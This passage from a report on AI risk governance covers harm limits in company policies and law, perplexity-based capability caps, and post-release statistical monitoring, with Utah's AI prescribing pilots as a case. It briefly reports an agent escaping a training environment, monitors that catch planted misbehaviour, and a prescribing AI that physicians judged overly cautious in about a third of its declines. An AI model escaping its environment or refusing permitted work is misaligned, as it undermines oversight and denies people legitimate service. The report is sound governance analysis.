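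For misuse classifiers, the full curve could help attackers by showing which kinds of request the system tends to miss. A developer could give the details to an independent auditor and publish the acceptance rates, the total harm and the range of weights on harm for which the chosen setting is best.

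## How companies and regulators set the level

Today's rules for frontier AI almost never include a harm bound. Developers are instead expected to argue that the risk is low enough, and in most cases they also judge whether their own argument succeeds.

### Company policies

Three leading developers have each published a policy on catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached its third version in September 2025. All three define capability thresholds, which are abilities that call for stronger safeguards, such as helping someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon.

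| Company | Standard for a model past a threshold | Who decides | If rivals have weaker safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | It may go ahead partly for that reason, if its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust approve |
| OpenAI | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | It may lower its requirements, on certain conditions |
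| Google DeepMind | Risk reduced to an acceptable level | Internal governance bodies | Its adoption of some safeguards may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |

Anthropic recommends its standard to the whole industry but does not promise to meet it if other companies don't. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

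Under its current policy, Anthropic still promises to delay models that can automate AI research in some situations. If it is clearly in the lead, it will hold such a model back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will wait until it matches them. The promise doesn't cover a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, when the temptation to go ahead is greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

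Under OpenAI's two thresholds, a model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for a coming model, Astra. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Acting when tests cannot rule out a danger, rather than waiting for them to confirm it, creates a safety margin of unspecified size.

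Anthropic's first policy put a number on its margin by requiring the company to test for dangerous abilities early enough to leave a sixfold buffer in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods). The company dropped the figure in October 2024. Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict such buffers with confidence.

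Policies stated in words leave a lot of room for interpretation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that unknown, severe misalignment throughout a model is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If these phrases mean 1% and 70%, the chance of unmitigated misalignment is 0.3%. If they mean 10% and 55%, it is 4.5%, fifteen times as high. OpenAI defines severe harm with numbers (thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) but sets no limit on its probability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that its sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so it "isn't much of a commitment".

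### European and Californian law

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide systems for high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets a loan, to reduce the residual risk until it "is judged to be acceptable". They must also test each system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they choose themselves in advance. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, they also assess their own compliance. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

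Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must instead assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed a code of practice for this, which independent experts drew up in 2025. Under its safety chapter, a developer has to

1. define tiers of risk in measurable terms, such as what a model at each tier can do,
2. add a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that work less well than expected,
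3. decide whether the risk is acceptable, and
4. go ahead only if it is, and otherwise restrict, delay or withdraw the model.

The code lets each developer choose its tiers and the size of the margin, but the Commission can challenge those choices. A developer that breaks the Act's rules on these models risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, covers risks of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage, but it sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be. Large developers have to publish a framework for managing these risks and follow it, or pay up to $1 million per violation. A developer can lower its standard by changing its framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification.

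GovAI notes that both the European and the Californian rules built on the companies' own policies. In turn, OpenAI (2026) has published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices meet the new legal requirements, though those practices are still based on its Preparedness Framework. Both laws mostly hold companies to levels that the companies chose themselves. This still improves on a voluntary policy, because a company that quietly ignores its own standard can now be fined.

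### Numbers in aviation and in AI

Aviation regulators also rely on the quality of the work when there isn't enough evidence to support a number. For aircraft systems, the limit is one catastrophic failure of each type in a billion flight hours. American guidance has looser limits for lesser failures, of about one in 10 million hours for hazardous ones and one in 100,000 for major ones. Regulators do not apply these rates to software, which fits Butler and Finelli's finding that nobody can test software for long enough to show such low failure rates. The standard regulators accept for aircraft software, DO-178C, assigns each program a level from A to E according to the worst failure it could contribute to. It then lists objectives for specifying, reviewing and testing the program, with 71 at level A and 26 at level D.

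Some AI laws set thresholds for the computing power used in training. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's definition of a frontier model starts at 10²⁶. Computing power is easy to measure, but it is only loosely related to harm, and the relationship changes over time. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

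In 2024, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung suggested that companies set a limit on risk and use it to work out capability thresholds. They suggested basing decisions mainly on those thresholds because estimates of risk are still unreliable.

Here is an invented example. Suppose a regulator lets a model add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Ten groups a year try to use the model for such an attack. A share m of them get past its safeguards, and the model raises each of those groups' chance of success by u. The added risk is about 10 × m × u, so the limit requires

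u ≤ 0.00001 / m

| Groups that get past the safeguards | Largest permitted increase in a group's chance of success | Trials without a success needed to show it at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001% | about 300,000 |
| 10% | 0.01% | about 30,000 |
| 1% | 0.1% | about 3,000 |

Better safeguards allow a more capable model under the same limit and make the limit easier to check. But nobody can run even 3,000 trials of a biological attack, so developers have to use substitutes, such as testing whether novices write better plans with the model than without it. Nobody knows how well these tests predict real attacks. The number of groups is also a guess, and if it is ten times too low, so is the estimated risk. The update to the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) still lists practical thresholds for unacceptable biological and chemical risk among its research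 priorities.

Even an unreliable number can be useful, because it exposes disagreement. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. If both groups had called the risk "low", nobody would have noticed the difference. The shuttles flew 135 missions in all, and two ended in disaster.

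### A limit on capability that rises with the safeguards

In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed a similar trade for the whole industry. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Labs would agree on a limit, and none would exceed it without showing that it had adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first limits would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

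To measure capability, they suggest perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist had made the case for it a week earlier (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). If a model gives probability pᵢ to the word or piece of a word that actually comes next at position i, then over N positions

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of 10% has a perplexity of 10, and one that always gives it 20% has a perplexity of 5. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity for every lab's models.

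Kaplan agrees that the measure has advantages. A lab can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. A limit based on this forecast could therefore stop a lab before it builds a dangerous model, whereas a misuse classifier only restricts a model that already exists. Kaplan also published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures.

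Kaplan's main objection is that perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, but it does not count towards the limit. A lab that had reached the limit would therefore have a strong incentive to do more reinforcement learning. A lab could also game the measure, for example by leaving out training text that resembles the test.

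Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much models would still improve under such a limit. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). At that rate, two years of progress under a cap would equal about one year without it. Ivanov is unsure that the result applies to the leading closed models, especially if labs under a cap could improve them only through later training and extra computing at the time of use. Labs would put more effort into both, so a cap might slow progress by less than half. It would still give safety researchers more time, and labs could combine perplexity with other measures, as Pachocki's plan allows.

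The proposal leaves out most of what would make it enforceable. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Perplexity measures only capability, so labs would also need a measure of their safeguards, such as the share of deliberately planted misbehaviour that their monitors catch, and an agreed result that would allow them to pass each limit.

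In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive proposes putting limits of this kind into law (Amodei, 2026). The legislation would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators embedded in each company, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

### Who should choose

Developers know their systems best and can change a setting within hours. But they earn money from a looser setting, while other people bear much of the risk. Suppose a company worth $100 billion can earn an extra $1 billion from a setting that adds a 1 in 500 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $2 billion, so the setting is bad for society. But even if the company is liable for the full damage, it cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $200 million and its owners still expect to profit.

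Companies that set their own goals also tend to judge whether they have met them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal, set in February 2026, to build an internal team or method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bounty programme combined. Anthropic announced in October that it had met the goal three months early. The comparison with outsiders' results makes this more convincing than an internal judgement alone, but Anthropic still chose the goal and wrote the report assessing it.

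Users can choose the level themselves when they are the ones who would suffer. One customer of the bill-paying assistant might accept 0.5% wrong payments to save time, while another prefers 0.2%. This doesn't work when a user wants help with a dangerous virus, because strangers would be at risk. Altman, Brockman and their colleague Ilya Sutskever once suggested that the public set broad limits democratically and that users have a lot of control within them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*.

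An independent certifier has less to gain from a loose setting than a developer does. Anthropic concludes in its policy that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. For now, the policy requires a full outside review only when a risk report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version of the report omits important information. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, but the company selects them, with the approval of its trust.

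Whether certifiers tell the truth can depend on how they are chosen and paid. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who checked their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were higher. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors became about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. AI companies could likewise pay into a common fund from which a public body hires the evaluators.

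A certifier can check whether a system meets a level, but has no special authority to decide how much risk strangers should bear. A legislature has that authority and can set a numerical limit. Since 2017, Dutch law has aimed to ensure that by 2050, everyone living behind the country's flood defences faces a risk of death by flooding of no more than 1 in 100,000 a year. Engineers work out how strong each dike must be to meet that limit. But legislatures are slow, and a threshold for AI can become outdated within a year, as the figures for computing power show. A law could set the tolerable level of harm, which changes slowly, and leave an agency to update the required tests and safeguards.

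### Competition and antitrust law

Anthropic justifies its softer policy by arguing that if only the careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI used similar reasoning when it reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025). In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to remain more protective than the rival.

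The argument is sound for a danger that a rival's model already poses. It is weaker when a company's own model adds a new danger, or when several companies each use the others as an excuse. Anthropic is partly protected against this because it has to state when it considers its models' risks significant in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are as dangerous.

Recent events suggest that companies have more freedom to slow down than this argument implies. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and accepted what it called "a real competitive cost". In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It had also activated part of its scaling policy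 that month, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Both companies were among the leaders, however, and a company struggling to catch up may not have that freedom.

A shared limit would spread the burden of slowing down, but competitors who agree to restrict their products risk breaking antitrust law. In the United States, a safety motive is not enough to protect them. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. Joint standards can also hold safety back. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

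Labs can reduce the legal risk by acting separately. As Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan, each lab would adopt the common limits individually. But a lab can abandon a limit as freely as it adopted it. A limit set by law avoids both problems, because companies don't have to agree with each other and none can opt out.

### What regulators leave out

Regulators have an incentive to be too strict. An official who approves a system that kills someone may face an inquiry, while one who blocks a life-saving system probably won't. Drug regulation shows how large this effect might be. American regulators normally want at most a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated in 2019 that the best limit for advanced pancreatic cancer would be above 20%, because the disease kills nearly all patients within a few years and they lose far more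 by missing a useful drug than by trying a useless one.

Regulators can also be biased toward allowing too much. A government that wants its companies to stay ahead of foreign ones may discount a catastrophe that has never happened, and regulators often depend on the industry for expertise. A law can counter both biases by requiring the regulator to publish, with each decision, the harm it expects from the system, the harm it expects if people do the same work, and the benefit it expects users to lose.

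## Checking the guarantee after release and widening the limits

A harm estimate made at release describes the system and conditions the developer tested, and both soon change. A change in who uses the system can break a guarantee even if the system handles each kind of task as well as before. In the earlier example, the bill-paying assistant got 0.05% of electricity bills and 1.5% of medical bills wrong. It met its 0.2% limit because medical bills were only a tenth of the total. If many older customers join and that share rises to three tenths, the overall error rate becomes 0.485%.

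A new tool can fail in ways that no calibration case covers. A model update can change what the scores mean, so the old threshold lets different bills through even if the new model is more accurate. Adversaries can also find the threshold by trial and error. If each version of a fake bill has a 2% chance of getting past it, a fraudster who sends 100 versions has an 87% chance of getting at least one through.

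A model update is the easiest of these to handle. The correct payments for the old calibration bills haven't changed, so the developer can run the new model on the same bills, provided nobody used them to train or tune it. Agents need more work because a new version may take different steps, which somebody has to check.

### Reweighting old cases

When only the mix of cases has changed, the developer can give more weight to the kinds of calibration case that have become more common. Feng and colleagues, who built the gate for phone agents, calculate the weight for each app by dividing how often it appears in current use by how often it appears in the calibration data. The same method can cover system versions, devices and languages. The developer needs records of what people use the agent for, but nobody has to judge whether the agent's recent actions were harmful.

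In the billing example, each medical bill in the calibration set gets a weight of 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each electricity bill gets 0.7/0.9 = 0.78. Uneven weights reduce the amount of evidence, which Opoku and Banahene measure by the effective sample size:

n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For 1,000 calibration bills, this is about 690. If medical bills rose to 90% of the total, it would be about 120, because the result would depend almost entirely on the 100 medical bills in the set.

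Reweighting assumes that the error rate for each kind of bill has stayed the same and that every kind now in use appears in the calibration set. An app that launched last week has no old cases to reweight. Feng and colleagues also cap the weights to keep the results stable, which can bring back some of the bias. With a cap of 2, medical bills would count as 22% of the total instead of 30%.

### Adjusting the threshold after each error

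Online conformal methods work without knowing how conditions have changed. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed one for prediction sets in 2021, and a similar rule works for the assistant's threshold τ. After each bill,

new τ = old τ + η(e − α)

where e is 1 if the assistant paid the bill wrongly and 0 otherwise, α is the harm bound and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 0.1% and η at 0.05, a wrong payment raises the threshold by about 0.05, and it takes 999 bills without another to bring it back down.

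Once the threshold is above 1, the assistant pays nothing, so it can't make another wrong payment until the threshold falls. This limits the total number of wrong payments, whatever bills arrive. If the threshold starts at 0.8, the assistant can make at most 15 wrong payments in 10,000 bills. α permits ten of these, and the other five could occur while the threshold climbs from 0.8 to just above 1.

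All 15 could still happen in the same week or to the same household. The rule also assumes that the developer promptly learns of every wrong payment. If users overlook some, the threshold falls when it should rise. And because the rule reacts only after an error, it works for payments a bank can refund but not for harms that must never happen even once.

### Repeated looks and threshold shopping

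A developer who watches results come in may be tempted to stop the test when they happen to look good. In the earlier example, extending a test from 2,995 payments to 4,742 after one error raised the chance of a false pass from 5% to 7.6%. A third check at about 6,300 payments, with up to two errors allowed, would raise it to 9.4%. If the developer kept adding checks forever, the assistant would be certain to pass eventually.

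Trying many thresholds has a similar effect. Suppose a developer tests ten thresholds, each on 2,995 fresh bills, and the true error rate at every one is 0.1%. There is a 40% chance that at least one falsely passes, yet a developer who published only that result would be claiming 95% confidence. Testing all ten on the same bills usually inflates the confidence less, because a sample with unusually few errors can let several thresholds pass together.

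The developer can avoid this by choosing a threshold on one set of bills and testing only that threshold on another. Dividing the permitted 5% among the ten thresholds, as in Dong and Shinnou's theorem, also works, but each threshold then needs 5,296 clean payments.

### Tests that allow constant watching

Sequential tests let the developer check the results after every payment. To test whether the error rate is below 0.1%, the developer starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1.0009 after each correct payment and by 0.1 after each wrong one. Each factor is the probability of that result at an error rate of 0.01% divided by its probability at an error rate of 0.1%.

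If the true rate of wrong payments is 0.1% or more, the score does not rise on average, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, by the share-price argument used for the cautious guardrail. The developer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.1% as soon as the score reaches 20. This takes 3,327 payments if none are wrong, 11% more than a test that checks the results only once. Each wrong payment adds about 2,560 to the number needed.

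A similar test can raise an alarm when the assistant gets worse. The score now rises fivefold after a wrong payment and falls by 0.8% after a correct one, and the alarm goes off if the score reaches 20. If the true error rate is at most 0.2%, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 5%. Three wrong payments in the first 200 would set off the alarm.

A long record of correct payments makes this alarm slow to go off. After 1,000 correct payments, it would take at least seven wrong ones to trigger it. The developer can restart the test every month, but then each month carries up to a 5% chance of a false alarm.

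Both tests assume that the developer learns whether each payment was right and that errors do not cluster.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is giving Nolla Health's acne-prescribing AI more autonomy over three stages of physician review, described in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). In the first, a physician approves every prescription for 100 patients before they receive it, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). In the second, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards. In the third, physicians check only a weekly sample.

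The table shows what a record without a serious error would support, counting one prescription per patient.

| Patients without a serious error | Upper bound on the serious-error rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 50 from one group, among the 500 | 5.8% |
| 200 since the last model update | 1.5% |

Even a rate of 0.6% would mean 60 serious errors among 10,000 patients. Acne can look different on dark skin, so the 5.8% bound might apply to patients with dark skin if only 50 of them took part. The last row applies if the company updates its model after the 300th patient and cannot show that the earlier results still hold.

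A clean record also depends on what the physicians notice. If they catch only 80% of serious errors, the bound after 500 patients is 0.75% instead of 0.6%. They review the decision rather than its outcome, so a reaction that appears weeks later enters the record only if somebody reports it. The pilot includes only adults without severe acne and only drugs applied to the skin, so its results provide little evidence about teenagers or pills.

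A clean record also would not show that the system can resist people who lie to it. In another Utah pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. About three months in, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but outside testers had found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

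The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says two physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. To advance, the system needs at least 95% agreement with physicians over hundreds of cases, rather than a clean record, and it must not miss any "hard stops", which are rules that exclude patients such as pregnant women. Ten disagreements in 200 cases would meet the 95% standard, but the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 8%. Many disagreements may be harmless, so the state needs to count the serious ones separately.

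Later checks can easily miss a problem. The same document describes the last stage as monthly audits of at least 10% of prescriptions. If the system wrote 1,000 prescriptions in a month and six contained serious errors, an audit of 100 chosen at random would have a 47% chance of including at least one of them.

### Evidence about declined cases

Widening a limit requires evidence about the cases the system has been declining. These are often harder, and an error-free record under the stricter limit, however long, doesn't show how the system would handle them. In the assistant's original test, dropping the rule about unusual amounts added 2,000 payments, of which 26 (1.3%) were wrong. That error rate was thirteen times the rate for the payments it was already making.

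Doctronic's physicians also reviewed the cases its AI declined. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The AI declined the other 28%, and physicians judged 31% of those decisions overly cautious, or about 9% of all requests. The company says it can tune the system to approve more requests, but without reviewing declined cases it would have had little idea which ones to approve.

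Fierce Healthcare also reports that in 97% of cases at least one of two physicians found renewal appropriate. A second physician reviewed a case only when the first had asked for more information, so the second review could raise the approval rate but never lower it. A fairer check would also give a second physician a random sample of the cases that the first approved.

The safest way to collect evidence about declined cases is to record what the system would have done while a person does the task. For example, when a bill-paying assistant declines a bill, the user pays it. The developer can then compare the user's payment with the one the assistant would have made and investigate when they differ.

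This doesn't work when nobody does the declined task. If a classifier blocks a question about a virus, nobody finds out whether the answer would have caused harm. Experts can judge a sample of blocked questions without releasing the answers, but that shows only what they think would have happened. When the possible harm is small and reversible, the developer can let through a few declined cases at random. At the third setting, the assistant declines 4,000 bills and would get 114 of them wrong, so letting it pay a random 1% of them would cause about one wrong payment.

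### Rules fixed in advance

Before release, the developer should write down what evidence will widen a limit, what event will narrow it, and who will act. For example, these rules could decide when the assistant may pay medical bills by itself:

| Event | What changes | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| The sequential test reaches 20 while users still approve every payment | The assistant pays medical bills of up to ₹2,000 by itself | A reviewer outside the product team |
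| The monthly alarm reaches 20 | Users approve every medical bill again | Software, immediately |
| The developer changes the model or adds a tool | Users approve every medical bill until new tests support the bound | The engineer making the change |
| The assistant pays a fraudster | Every copy stops paying medical bills | Staff on call, within an hour |
| A year passes | The permission ends unless the reviewer renews it | Software |

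Utah's system has similar parts. Companies can propose safety benchmarks, but the Utah Office of AI Policy and the regulating agency must approve them. The office says missing a benchmark stops the advance rather than extending the timeline. A company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the event immediately returns the AI system to full physician review.

Narrowing what the system may do after a single harmful event can be too strict for lesser harms. A system that causes harm in one of 1,000 cases and handles 1,000 cases a month has a 63% chance of triggering such a rule each month, even though it is well within an agreed maximum harm rate of 0.6%. The interruption is useful for severe harms because it gives the company time to find the cause, but an alarm that allows for a few errors is more sensible for small wrong payments.

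Making a test easier partway through is a form of threshold shopping. Utah made one of Doctronic's rules stricter instead. The AI originally needed 250 prescriptions in total to qualify for the second phase, but now needs 250 in each medication group. If ten groups had shared the original 250 equally and none contained a serious error, the upper bound on each group's serious error rate would have been 11%. Under the new rule, it would be 1.2%.

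### Why restrictions are hard to restore

Tightening a limit usually takes less evidence than loosening it. Opoku and Banahene prove that any threshold stricter than the one their rule selects keeps the same guarantee, so a developer can tighten the threshold without new tests. But restoring a restriction can be much harder in practice than removing it, because users come to depend on the service and the developer on the revenue. If the developer has released a model's weights, it cannot withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

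In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, 2026) explains that the state refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. The state kept the power to change or cancel the pilot. Doctronic's co-founder has since described repeat use as "off the charts", so cancelling the pilot later would affect patients who have come to rely on it.

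When a permission expires, the restriction applies again unless the permission is extended. Utah's agreements last at most 12 months, with up to two 12-month extensions, and the acne pilot is due to end on 5 October 2027. To decide whether to extend a pilot, the state also needs to know how much it benefits patients. About three months into Doctronic's pilot, there was no robust evidence of benefits because most of those measurements were planned for later phases.
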